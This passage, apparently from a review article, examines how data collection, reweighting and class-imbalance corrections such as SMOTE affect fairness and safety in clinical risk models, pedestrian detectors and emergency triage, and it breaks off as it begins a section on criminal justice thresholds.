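Better overall performance did not always mean better accuracy for the worst-served group. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83%. At hospital 199, the same method lowered it from 75% to 50%, although overall AUC rose. The paper suggests that small samples may be the cause. In a group of eight patients, that drop would mean two more wrong predictions.

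Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, then asked whether a developer could help a particular ethnic group by choosing sources that include more of it. They used the same 12 hospitals, as well as MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, which they divided into elective, emergency and urgent admissions. In the eICU experiments, each model started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and was tested on 400 others. The researchers added data in two ways:

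- They added 1,000 patients from another hospital, or 1,000 more from the same one as a control.
- They added only the other hospital's patients from one ethnic group, up to 1,000 of them.

With the researchers' main model, a logistic regression, increasing a group's share of the training data or the number of its members did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. Choosing sources where the group's records looked most similar did not reliably help either. The table shows the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers added a whole hospital's data.

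| Patients | Best addition | Median addition | Worst addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

The choice of hospital thus changed results by about six to ten points, and a group's share was a poor guide to which hospital to choose. Overall results could also hide harm to one group. At hospital 167, every addition raised overall AUC but lowered it for Black patients.

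These experiments could have missed a weak effect of a group's share, because many of the groups were tiny. In MIMIC-IV, the correlations between share and accuracy ranged from −0.62 to 0.58, but none was statistically significant because each was based on only nine combinations of admission types. With a neural network that reads records as a sequence, all three strategies significantly predicted gains for Black patients, but not for the other groups.

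Tan and colleagues found that a better predictor is mean discrepancy, their term for the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that does. If a model predicts death for 10% of a group and 4% die, at least 6% of its predictions for that group are wrong. Adding data that reduced this discrepancy for a minority group tended to raise the model's accuracy for that group. A developer can measure the discrepancy only after training on the new data, so it can help them reject a bad source but not decide which one to pay for.

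Recalibrating the models' scores afterwards did not reliably make up for a bad choice of added data. According to the paper's text, combining added data with recalibration improved the worst cases, but its figures show this only for white patients. For patients classed as "other", recalibration increased the worst loss from 3.4 to 13 points.

Accuracy is also a weak measure of safety here. Only 5% to 10% of patients died at most of these hospitals, so a model that predicts survival for everyone would be at least 90% accurate and miss every death.

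### Collection as surveillance

Members of a group may have reasons to refuse data collection even when more data would help them. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) object to advice from Dutta and colleagues, among others, to gather more features about disadvantaged groups. They argue that collecting data is often a form of surveillance, which in the United States has fallen heavily on Black activists, Muslims and immigrants. A developer who gathers more data only about such groups reduces one inequality by making surveillance more unequal. The burden also varies by person. Disclosing gender identity, for example, exposes transgender people to more discrimination than others, so a method that assumes disclosing a feature burdens everyone equally understates the burden on them.

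Chasalow and Levy add that being represented in a dataset doesn't give people control over how it is used or guarantee that they will benefit from it. They cite a 2019 workshop called "Please Don't Include Us".

The strength of this objection depends on what happens to the people a system flags. A patient whose tumour goes undetected is worse off, so leaving a group out of the training data puts its members at risk. But when police use face recognition to track protesters, a high miss rate may protect the people the system misses, and better data would make them less safe by making the system more accurate. A false match can still lead to an innocent person's arrest, however.

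Cooper and Abrams suggest treating surveillance as a constraint, by asking how much is tolerable and whether a few high-quality features would be enough. Alloula and colleagues' method could help limit data collection. If a model's embeddings barely separate two ethnic groups, gathering more records from one of them will probably achieve little, and the developer can spend the money on more varied camera views, which any patient can supply. Developers still need group labels for some people to measure the separation. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse their findings to justify not investing in data for marginalised groups.

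### Samples unlike the setting of use

Poe and El Mestari (2023) object in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that collecting extra data from chosen groups produces a sample "far from being representative of the real world distribution", and that accuracy measured on a test set chosen the same way is misleading. They add that a developer who only wants similar outcomes for each group can adjust the existing data or the model's outputs instead of paying for more data.

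A test set with equal numbers of cases from each group can misstate a system's overall miss rate. Suppose a system misses 2% of cases in group A and 10% in group B. The balanced test set gives a miss rate of 6%, but if 90% of cases in the population belong to A, the true rate is 2.8%. The developer can calculate the true rate by weighting each group's miss rate by its share of the population (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%).

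The objection has less force for training data. Rolf and colleagues' formula implies that the sample that gives the lowest average error in the population need not resemble the population. Adjustments also can't fully replace new data, because they mostly move errors between groups, whereas more examples can reduce variance.

A developer who wants the training data to reflect the population can also weight the examples, giving each one from group g the weight γ/α, where γ is the group's share of the population and α its share of the sample. If A makes up 90% of the population and B 10%, and the sample has 500 examples from each, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B. Chasalow and Levy trace this idea to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work in survey statistics, which allowed a sampling method to count as representative even if it produced a disproportionate sample, provided that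 the statistician knows each person's chance of selection.

Weighting reduces precision. By a standard rule of thumb, those 1,000 weighted examples estimate the overall average about as precisely as 610 examples drawn in proportion, although they give a much better estimate for B. The loss is greater when a group is scarce. If B supplies only ten of the 1,000 examples, each has a weight of ten, and a single odd record can distort the result.

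Correcting each group's share of the training data does not remove differences between groups that exist in the population. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) reports on models trained to predict high incomes from census data, where women made up 30% of the training sample but half of the test sample. Weighting the training data to correct this mismatch raised accuracy only from 82.9% to 83.1%, and the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners still differed by about eight percentage points. Forcing those shares to be equal lowered accuracy to about 78.5%.

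Weighting also depends on the sampled members of a group resembling those the system will be used on. If the extra patients from B come from another hospital, weighting corrects for their number but not for differences in equipment or treatment. A developer therefore needs a separate test set, collected where the system will be used, whatever the training data look like. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a proposal that each healthcare provider should keep its own test set.

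For small groups, even that may not be enough. A random test set of 400 patients from hospital 199 would include about seven Black patients. Probably none of them would have died, so the hospital could not calculate a miss rate for Black patients. It could test on every Black patient in its records, but the database holds only 42, and at a typical death rate two to four of them would have died.

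## Does correcting class imbalance make a system fairer as well as safer?

The intensive-care models in the last section had few deaths to learn from. This is class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer in the training data than the other. Group imbalance is a separate problem, where the data includes far fewer people from one group than from another. The usual remedies for class imbalance ignore groups, so they can reduce misses overall while widening the gap between groups.

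### Why models miss rare cases

Ordinary training rewards a model for being right on average, so missing every rare case costs it little. Bayes' rule shows how a model comes to miss them:

odds that a case is positive = (positives ÷ negatives in the training data) × strength of evidence

A model normally flags a case when the odds that it is positive exceed 1. If 1% of the training cases are positive, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the case's features must be more than 99 times as common among positives as among negatives. If the classes are the same size, the features only need to be more common among positives.

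Developers have four common ways to make the classes more equal:

- Oversampling copies positive records.
- Undersampling discards negative records, along with whatever the model could have learned from them.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) invents positive records. It picks a real one, x, and one of its five nearest positive neighbours, y, and creates x + λ(y − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. From patients aged 60 and 70 with blood pressures of 140 and 160, λ = 0.3 gives a patient aged 63 with a blood pressure of 146.
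- Reweighting makes each positive record count for more.

Each method multiplies the starting odds by a factor r. Making the classes equal requires r = negatives ÷ positives. A 50% cut-off on the balanced model then flags roughly the same people as a cut-off at the base rate on the original model, so a developer can get much the same effect by leaving the data alone and lowering the cut-off.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets using six learning methods. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of comparisons on a measure that combines the true positive and true negative rates, but in only 49.7% on AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. With two strong methods, random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the cut-off without resampling beat SMOTE even on the combined measure. An earlier benchmark by Kovács found that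 oversampling raised average AUC, but it included neither strong methods of this kind nor tuned cut-offs.

Developers should set the test data aside first and balance only the training data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE resample the data before splitting it, which can put near-copies of test cases into the training data and make a system look safer than it is. They cite a review of more than 20 studies predicting premature birth. The studies' near-perfect scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before oversampling.

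### Equal classes, unequal groups

Suppose a training set has 700 records from group A, 210 of them positive, and 300 from group B, 30 of them positive. That makes 240 positives and 760 negatives. A developer who copies positives until there are 760 multiplies each group's positives by 3.17. The table compares this with other ways of balancing the data.

| Balancing | A: positive, negative | B: positive, negative | Positive share in A and B | Gap |
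| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 210, 490 | 30, 270 | 30% and 10% | 20 points |
| Equal classes | 665, 490 | 95, 270 | 58% and 26% | 32 points |
| Equal groups | 210, 490 | 70, 630 | 30% and 10% | 20 points |
| Equal classes within each group | 490, 490 | 270, 270 | 50% and 50% | none |
| All four combinations equal | 490, 490 | 490, 490 | 50% and 50% | none |

Equalising the classes treats positives the same way in both groups, so the odds of being positive stay 3.9 times as high in A as in B. The gap widens because tripling the odds adds more percentage points to 30% than to 10%. It widens more when outcomes are rarer. If two groups of equal size have base rates of 3% and 1%, equalising the classes widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 27.

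This matters most for people about whom the model has little information besides their group. Before balancing, it predicts "negative" for such people in both groups. After balancing, their predicted probability of being positive is 58% in A and 26% in B, so the model predicts "positive" only for those in A. It therefore identifies every positive case among these people in A and none in B.

Balancing all four combinations of class and group removes the gap in the training data but increases variance, because each of the 30 real positives in B must appear about 16 times to make 490.

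Equal numbers of records also don't guarantee equal miss rates. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, point out that balancing changes how many records each combination of group and class has but not what those records look like. If the classes are harder to separate in one group than in another, they remain so after balancing.

They also derived how adding positives from B changes a model that doesn't use group membership. If the developer adds them until B's base rate matches A's, the odds for a case with features x grow by a factor of

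1 + (R − 1) × w(x)

where R is the ratio of the groups' odds, here 3.9, and w(x) is B's share of the positives with those features. The odds rise 3.9-fold where all such positives come from B, 2.4-fold where half do, and not at all where none do. Equalising the classes raises the odds 3.17-fold everywhere.

One simulation used 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives from group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives from group B. The groups' true positive rates differed by 28 percentage points. Balancing the four combinations of group and label cut this gap to 21–24 points, depending on the method, and raised accuracy from 62% to 73–76% on test data with equal numbers of each combination. Searching for the best amount of data to add to each combination reduced the gap further, to 14–17 points, with little loss of accuracy.

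### Experiments on real data

The Adult dataset, the census data on high earners from earlier sections, closely resembles the example, with base rates of 30% for men and 11% for women. In *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) trained a logistic regression on these data using each of four class-balancing methods. Balancing raised the true positive rate from 42% to 70–74%, depending on the method, and the false positive rate from 7% to 23–25%. It also widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 24 percentage points to 34–37.

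If a high income were a dangerous condition, SMOTE would prevent about 67 misses and add about 137 false positives per 1,000 people. This would make the system safer only if a miss did more than twice the harm of a false positive.

(One fairness score in the paper, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, improved under three of the four methods, from 0.12 to 0.08 or 0.09. This is hard to square with the paper's other figures, which imply an average of about 0.3 after random copying. The text says that all four methods damaged fairness.)

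The results also depended on the learning method. With a random forest, SMOTE raised the true positive rate from 51% to 61% and the false positive rate by only one percentage point. The gap in true positive rates between groups fell from 17 points to 16.

Chakraborty and colleagues then balanced all four combinations of class and sex with their own method, Fair-SMOTE. The logistic regression's gap in true positive rates fell to 2 points, with a true positive rate of 71%. However, Fair-SMOTE also deletes training records for which a model's prediction changes when the researchers switch the person's recorded sex, so balancing may not explain all of the improvement. The method did not always find more positives. On records of 297 heart patients, the gap between age groups fell from 13 points to 7, but the true positive rate fell from 72% to 66%.

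Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, tested Fair Oversampling, a method that equalises the classes within each group. The table gives their results for a support vector machine, with men and women as the groups. The error gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly. The second column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how equalising the classes changes the gap between each group's share of positives.

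| Dataset | Gap in positive shares, before and after | Error gap: unaltered, SMOTE, Fair Oversampling | Balanced accuracy, in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 19, 30 points | 18.9, 30.9, 4.2 points | 70.5%, 80.4%, 79.4% |
| COMPAS | 12, 12 points | 20.2, 21.8, 2.5 points | 66.4%, 67.0%, 66.8% |
| German Credit | 7, 9 points | 10.5, 5.3, 3.1 points | 64.9%, 70.6%, 70.0% |

Fair Oversampling improved both accuracy and fairness on all three datasets, and its balanced accuracy was at most about one point below SMOTE's. SMOTE reduced fairness most on Adult, where the groups' base rates differ most and the classes are most imbalanced. It changed little on COMPAS, where the classes are already nearly balanced. Base rates don't explain why SMOTE halved the error gap on German Credit, but that dataset has only 1,000 records, so chance may have played a part.

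Other studies also suggest that developers should balance both classes and groups, but they don't show that this is always enough. Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, found that a version of SMOTE for streaming data often introduced bias, and that balancing the groups as well reduced it. But when *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) used synthetic records to balance student dropout data, unfairness persisted.

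### Fraud at one in a hundred

When positives are very rare, balancing only the groups achieves little. Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, used simulated bank data in which 1.1% of applications were fraudulent and about 4% came from people aged 50 or over. When they equalised only the age groups, four of the five methods they tried found no fraud.

Using equal numbers of fraud and non-fraud cases made the models flag cases again, but the reported results look too good. A logistic regression has a precision (the share of flagged cases that are fraud) of 77% and an accuracy of 76%. If 1.1% of applications are fraudulent, a model that wrongly flags a quarter of honest applicants would have a precision of about 3%, so the researchers probably scored it on balanced data.

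They then searched for the best mix of class and group balancing for each model, and tested the resulting models on data with the real share of fraud. The random forest with the best mix found 22% of the fraud, with a precision of 17%. It flagged older applicants 0.58 times as often as younger ones, which is outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that the paper treats as fair. The ratio had been 1.0 on the small sample used in the search. A perfect detector would also fall outside the paper's range, because fraud was 3.5 times as common among the older applicants.

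### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many people a model flags before correction. A model that flags almost nobody misses most positives in every group, so a class correction can open a gap in miss rates simply because the model begins to find cases. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, making positives rarer in group B at first widened the gap for an uncorrected model. When those positives became extremely rare, the gap shrank because the model was missing more positives in both groups.

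Some fairness methods equalize error rates between groups by missing most of the positives in each. In *AdaFair*, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019) compared methods on 299,285 census records, of which 6% were positive. An earlier fairness method had a combined gap in error rates of only 2 percentage points between men and women, but it found fewer than 20% of the positives in either group.

AdaFair had the same 2-point gap and found more than 80% of the positives in both groups. It trains a series of simple classifiers, each of which gives more weight to the cases the previous one got wrong. If the classifiers so far miss 30% of B's positives and 20% of A's, AdaFair gives the latest misses in B an extra 10% of weight. It then keeps the number of classifiers that gives the lowest sum of the gap and the balanced error, which counts both classes equally. A standard method without either correction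 had a gap of 28 points, and one with only SMOTE added had a gap of 36.

On bank marketing data in which 11% of examples were positive, selecting the AdaFair model by balanced error instead of ordinary error raised its true positive rate by 56 percentage points in both groups. The share of negatives it classified correctly fell by 8 or 9 points.

The choice of fairness measure also matters. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) examined every possible set of results for 56 people and found that the gap in true positive rates is more sensitive to class imbalance than the gap in accuracy. In the worked example, one more miss among group B's 30 positives lowers its true positive rate by 3.3 percentage points but its accuracy by only 0.3.

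### What happens to risk scores

Balancing also changes what a model's scores mean. If balancing multiplies the starting odds by r, the model's predicted odds are about r times the true odds. In the worked example, r is 3.17, so a true risk of 10% appears as 26%. With 1% positives, r is 99 and a true risk of 1% appears as 50%.

This matters when a developer sets a cut-off by weighing harms. Suppose a miss does 9 units of harm and a false positive does 1. For a person whose risk is p, the expected harm is 1 − p from flagging and 9p from not flagging, so the developer should flag anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the developer applies the same cut-off to scores with r = 99, the system will flag everyone whose true risk is above 0.11%.

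Clinical studies have found inflated scores of this kind. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports that oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE all made logistic regressions strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome and did not improve their ranking of patients. In *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, SMOTE raised a logistic regression's average calibration error from 1.8 to 17.9 percentage points. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, rose from 0.076 to 0.130, which is worse than the score of about 0.10 from giving every patient the base rate of 11.4%.

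If balancing changes only the class shares, dividing the odds by r corrects the scores. SMOTE also changes what the positives look like, so developers usually recalibrate on held-out data with the real class shares. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed frequencies, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that either method restored calibration to about its original level in models built from decision trees, without changing how they ranked cases. But Intharah and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration.

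Balancing all four combinations makes r differ between the groups, at 2.3 for A and 9 for B in the worked example. If the model can tell the groups apart, a score of 50% means a true risk of about 30% in A but only 10% in B. Correcting this requires a separate recalibration curve for each group. However, applying a single cut-off to the corrected scores treats equal risks equally again, which undoes much of what the balancing did for B. Separate curves also need enough positives from each group, and setting aside a fifth of B's records would provide only about six positives.

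A developer who wants to flag B's cases at a lower risk can instead leave the data unchanged and give B its own cut-off. On two financial datasets, *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) found that separate cut-offs gave higher balanced accuracy than synthetic oversampling, both overall and for the worst-served group.

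## When is unequal accuracy itself a safety hazard?

When failing to detect someone can lead to injury, the people a system misses most often are also in the most danger. The clearest case is pedestrian detection, in which software draws a box around each person in a camera image. The studies that compare groups have tested research detectors on single images, whereas a vehicle's camera captures the same person many times, and the vehicle may carry other sensors and often has a driver.

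### Children and adults

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled 589 pedestrians in a standard set of street photographs by age and sex, and compared how well 33 detectors found them. Twenty-seven of the detectors missed a higher proportion of children than of adults. These included all of the 24 most accurate detectors, which missed children 1.4 times as often on average. The difference between men and women was not statistically significant. However, only about 40 of the pedestrians were children, and most of the detectors predate modern neural networks.

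A much larger study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested eight neural-network detectors, four for objects of many kinds and four for pedestrians only, on 8,311 images from four datasets of real street scenes. The researchers used 16,070 gender labels, 20,115 age labels and 3,513 skin-tone labels. They counted a person as detected if the predicted box and the true box overlapped on more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

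In the revised version of the paper, the detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. The table shows four of the detectors, and its adult figures are based on a random 80% of the adults.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 points |
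| RetinaNet | 14.2% | 44.3% | 30.1 points |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 points |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.2% | 16.8 points |

CSP has the smallest gap of all eight detectors, but it misses almost twice as many children as Faster R-CNN does. A carmaker that chose CSP for its small gap would put children in more danger. Brandão found the same problem on a smaller scale. The most accurate detector in that comparison missed children almost twice as often as adults but still found more children than the runner-up.

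Li and colleagues also checked whether the gap came from having so few children in the test (591, judging by the percentages). They repeated the test with only 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, and the gap stayed about the same. This is a weak check, because removing adults at random should barely change the adult miss rate. It also cannot show whether a shortage of children in the *training* data causes the gap.

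### The skin-tone correction

The best-known claim about pedestrian detectors is that they are worse at seeing people with dark skin. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight detectors on American driving scenes with 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people. It measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds real people and falls when it draws boxes where there are none. The average score was 67.1% for light-skinned people and 55.9% for dark-skinned people when a box had to overlap the true one by at least 75%, but 92.0% and 91.4% when the required overlap was 50%.

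The detectors found both groups about equally well, but located dark-skinned people less precisely. A badly placed box can give a car the wrong position for a person, though this is less dangerous than no box. Wilson and colleagues also warned that their sample was too small. Confirming a true gap of five points would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people.

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, from August 2023, seemed to supply stronger evidence. It reported a miss rate 7.52 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians than for light-skinned ones. King's College London's press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) publicised this figure and attributed the gap to training images with too few dark-skinned people. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classed the finding as an "AI Hazard"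 in *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023).

The revised paper reports a gap of 0.44 points, and its detailed results show that the gap has also reversed, with the detectors missing light-skinned people slightly more often. The next table compares the versions. The revised rates are sums over the paper's results for different levels of image contrast.

| Detector | First version: light, dark | Revised version: light, dark |
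| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOX | 8.1%, 38.8% | 5.2%, 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 10.8%, 38.8% | 8.3%, 4.4% |
| Average of the other six | 38.3%, 38.5% | 37.9%, 38.2% |
| Average of all eight | 31.1%, 38.6% | 30.1%, 29.7% |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced all of the original gap. The percentages imply that each missed exactly 306 of the 789 dark-skinned people, which is an unlikely coincidence for two different designs. In the revised version, they missed 30 and 35. The results for the four pedestrian-only detectors are the same in both versions. The researchers therefore most likely made an error in running or scoring YOLOX and RetinaNet on some of the images.

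The study thus no longer supports the claim that detectors miss dark-skinned people more often on average, so there is no average gap for unbalanced training data to explain. Individual detectors still differ. CSP's miss rate was 3.4 points higher for dark-skinned people, and RetinaNet's was 3.9 points higher for light-skinned people. The revision doesn't affect Wilson and colleagues' finding about imprecise boxes, though that finding comes from a small sample. The finding about children changed little, from 19.67 to 20.14 points.

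### Night, rain and contrast

Detectors miss more people in the dark, and the gaps between groups grow on average. In the first version of Li and colleagues' paper, the miss rate was about 20% for both men and women by day, but 36.6% for men and 40.1% for women at night. For adults, the miss rate rose from 21.7% by day to 41.9% at night, and for children from 43.8% to 68.5%, so the gap widened from 22 to 27 percentage points. The researchers later rescored some of the detectors, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but the revised paper still reports a significant gender gap at night and smaller gaps by day.

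Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that fairness reduces accuracy, since brighter scenes had both fewer misses and smaller gaps. It does show that the two can improve together, but designers can't control daylight. Li and colleagues suggest brightening the images or raising their contrast, which they did not test, and processing an image cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record. Their evidence on contrast is also weak, since the gap between children and adults was 18.1 points in the images with the highest contrast and 18.3 in those with the lowest.

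The detectors also differed at night in ways the averages don't show. With three of the four pedestrian-only detectors, the gap between children and adults narrowed after dark. Averaged over all four, it fell from 20 points to 18, while the share of children missed rose from 49% to 80%. Rain raised the miss rate from 18% to 29% for adults and from 39% to 51% for children, which left the gap at about 21 points (though the rainy scenes seem to have included only 20 children). Anyone monitoring only the gap would have seen little change in the rain and an improvement at night, even though the share of children missed rose in both conditions.

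### Physical causes and data causes

A detector may miss children because its training data contains too few of them. Brandão points out that children were only 18% of the French population and are in school for much of the day, so random street photographs contain few of them. Adding examples or weighting them better may help, within the limits described earlier. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of dark-skinned people in training, the strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for dark-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for light-skinned people.

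Physical conditions can also reduce the information in an image. A child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and darkness or a parked car can obscure most of the child. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. In the earlier breakdown of errors, this is noise, which more photographs from the same camera do not reduce.

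Researchers can rarely tell from photographs whether a gap in detection accuracy comes from people's appearance or from the conditions, because people of different groups also appear at different distances and in different light. *ICON²* (2023) raises this problem for comparisons by skin tone. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) addressed it by using a driving simulator to vary the fog, the darkness and the pedestrian's skin tone or body size separately. Skin tone and body size affected detection, but the effect depended on the mix of people in the scene.

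Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, grouped pedestrians by pose and by which parts of the body the camera could see. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a low confidence cut-off, the average miss rate was 22%, with large differences between situations:

- Hiding an ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21 points on average. Hiding a shoulder, elbow or wrist raised it by 12 points, and hiding an eye, an ear or the nose by 5.
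- The detectors missed people with straight, parallel legs 7 points more often than people whose legs were bent or apart.
- They missed people seen from the side 6 points more often than people seen from behind, and 3 points more often than people facing the car.

The side view matters because a person seen from the side is often crossing the road. Excluding people who appeared less than 110 pixels tall hardly changed the differences by pose, so small size does not explain them. A child stepping out from behind a parked car is likely to have several of these disadvantages at once.

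Detectors that missed fewer people generally had smaller gaps. Cascade R-CNN missed 6% of people, and hiding the left ankle added 6 points to its miss rate. MGAN missed 42% and had a gap of 32 points. The general-purpose YOLOv12-X was an exception, missing only 19% but with a gap of 33 points. Training can also narrow a gap that has a physical cause. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a smaller version of YOLOv12 further on pictures of pedestrians, its gap for hidden ankles fell from 33 points to 21, presumably because it learned to recognise people by their upper bodies. However, its overall miss rate at the same cut-off rose from 20% to 23%.

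Another remedy is to act on less certain detections. Lowering Cascade R-CNN's confidence threshold from 0.75 to 0 reduced its miss rate from 10.8% to 1.2%, and the gap between side and back views from 4.1 points to 0.4. But a lower threshold also produces more false positives, and Pathiraja and colleagues note that braking suddenly for a person who isn't there can itself cause a crash.

### What a smaller image means for a moving car

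A car approaching a child will usually detect the child eventually, but later than it would detect an adult. The height of a person's image in pixels is

image height = f × real height / distance

where f depends on the camera. Suppose that f is 1,500 and a detector needs an image 60 pixels tall. It detects an adult of 1.7 metres at 42.5 metres, but a child of 1.1 metres only at 27.5 metres. Suppose also that the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second.

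- At 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres to stop, so it stops in time for both.
- At 70 km/h it needs about 37 metres. It stops for the adult but hits the child at about 41 km/h.

In this example, more photographs of children would help only if they enabled the detector to work with fewer pixels. A sharper camera, a lower speed or a different kind of sensor would address the cause more directly. Lidar, for instance, does not depend on daylight because it measures distance with its own laser pulses. But it does not guarantee equal treatment, since a smaller body reflects fewer pulses, and Brandão warns that lidar datasets may have biases of their own.

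### Evidence from cars on the road

Tests of cars on sale confirm that darkness and clothing affect pedestrian crash prevention. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2025) reports that automatic emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%. The effect is negligible on dark roads, although most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night (Claims Journal, 2025).

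Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small 2023 SUVs with a mannequin in different clothing and under different lighting. Government Technology (2025) reports that when the mannequin wore reflective strips like those worn by construction workers, two of the three cars hit it in almost every scenario, though they often slowed first. The disadvantaged group here is people who wear reflective strips to be seen, including those whose jobs require it.

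Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians at night. In night-time tests by AAA, an American motoring organisation, cars avoided none of the collisions in 2019 but 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. High-visibility clothing helped some of the cars' pedestrian safety systems but made others fail to detect the pedestrian at all.

None of these results compares children with adults, and the mannequin in the reflective strips was an adult. Jie Zhang, who worked on the eight-detector study, says in King's College London's press release that carmakers do not publish details of their detectors but usually build on the same open-source systems, so their detectors must have the same biases. This is plausible for children, because a small image is a problem for any camera. Whether such a bias leads to more collisions depends on the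 rest of the car.

### Emergency patients

A medical case shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a gap is real. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that uses ambulance records to sort patients at a German emergency department by urgency. The table gives the share of patients in the two most urgent categories whom the model placed correctly.

| Patients | Most urgent | Second most urgent |
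| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 86% | 53% |
| Under 18 | 78% | 40% |
| Over 85 | 88% | 44% |
| No age recorded | 67% | 45% |

The model gave a less urgent rating to 22% of the children labelled most urgent, compared with 14% of all patients with that label. This looks like a hazard because a delay can be fatal for these patients, but the model may have been right to rate some of the children lower. A manual check found that about 30% of the triage labels were wrong, and staff are known to overrate children's urgency.

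The largest gap affects patients with no recorded age. Missing data causes this gap, and the hospital could reduce it by asking ambulance crews to record at least an estimate.

The danger also depends on what the hospital does with the model's ratings. A nurse who promptly assesses every patient without relying on the model can correct its misses. But if the ratings decide which patients the nurse sees first, a child whose rating is too low waits longer to see the nurse, who could notice the mistake.

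### Severity, exposure and backup

For each group, the expected harm per person is roughly

harm = e × m × b × s

where e is how often a person is in a position to be harmed, m is the miss rate, b is the chance that every backup fails after a miss, and s is the severity of the result. A disparity in m is harmless if any of the other factors is zero. If a phone misses a face when it sorts holiday photographs, s is close to zero.

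At the average miss rates of 44% for children and 24% for adults, a child runs 1.8 times the risk of an adult if everything else is equal. If children also step into the road twice as often, and the backups fail twice as often for them, the ratio is 7.4. Brandão adds that many ethical theories give children a stronger claim to protection, which would also raise the weight on s.

One backup is to look again. If a detector's misses were independent from image to image, it would miss a child in five consecutive images 1.6% of the time and an adult 0.08% of the time. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 1.5, but the child would be about 20 times as likely as the adult to be missed. In practice the misses are not independent, because a parked car that hides a child in one image probably hides the child in the next. Successive detections can also disagree. Pathiraja and colleagues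 recount that before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car's software classified the victim first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and changed its prediction of the person's path each time.

Exposure depends on how the whole vehicle drives, and two recent American cases concern how robotaxis drive near schools and school buses. Jackson Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that regulators began investigating in November 2026 whether Waymo's cars still drive past stopped school buses after a software recall in 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The same regulator is considering a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones.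 NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the petition lists four reported incidents and no crashes. Both cases concern places where children are likely to step into the road, though neither is about detection. Speed matters in such places because, in the example above, an extra 20 km/h was enough to turn a late detection into a collision.

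## What can a fairness constraint cost in safety?

A detector that misses a child endangers that child. In criminal justice, the two kinds of error hurt different people. A court that releases a dangerous defendant puts others at risk, while one that detains a harmless defendant takes away weeks or months of that person's freedom. A rule that distributes detention more equally can therefore make the public less safe.

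### One threshold or two

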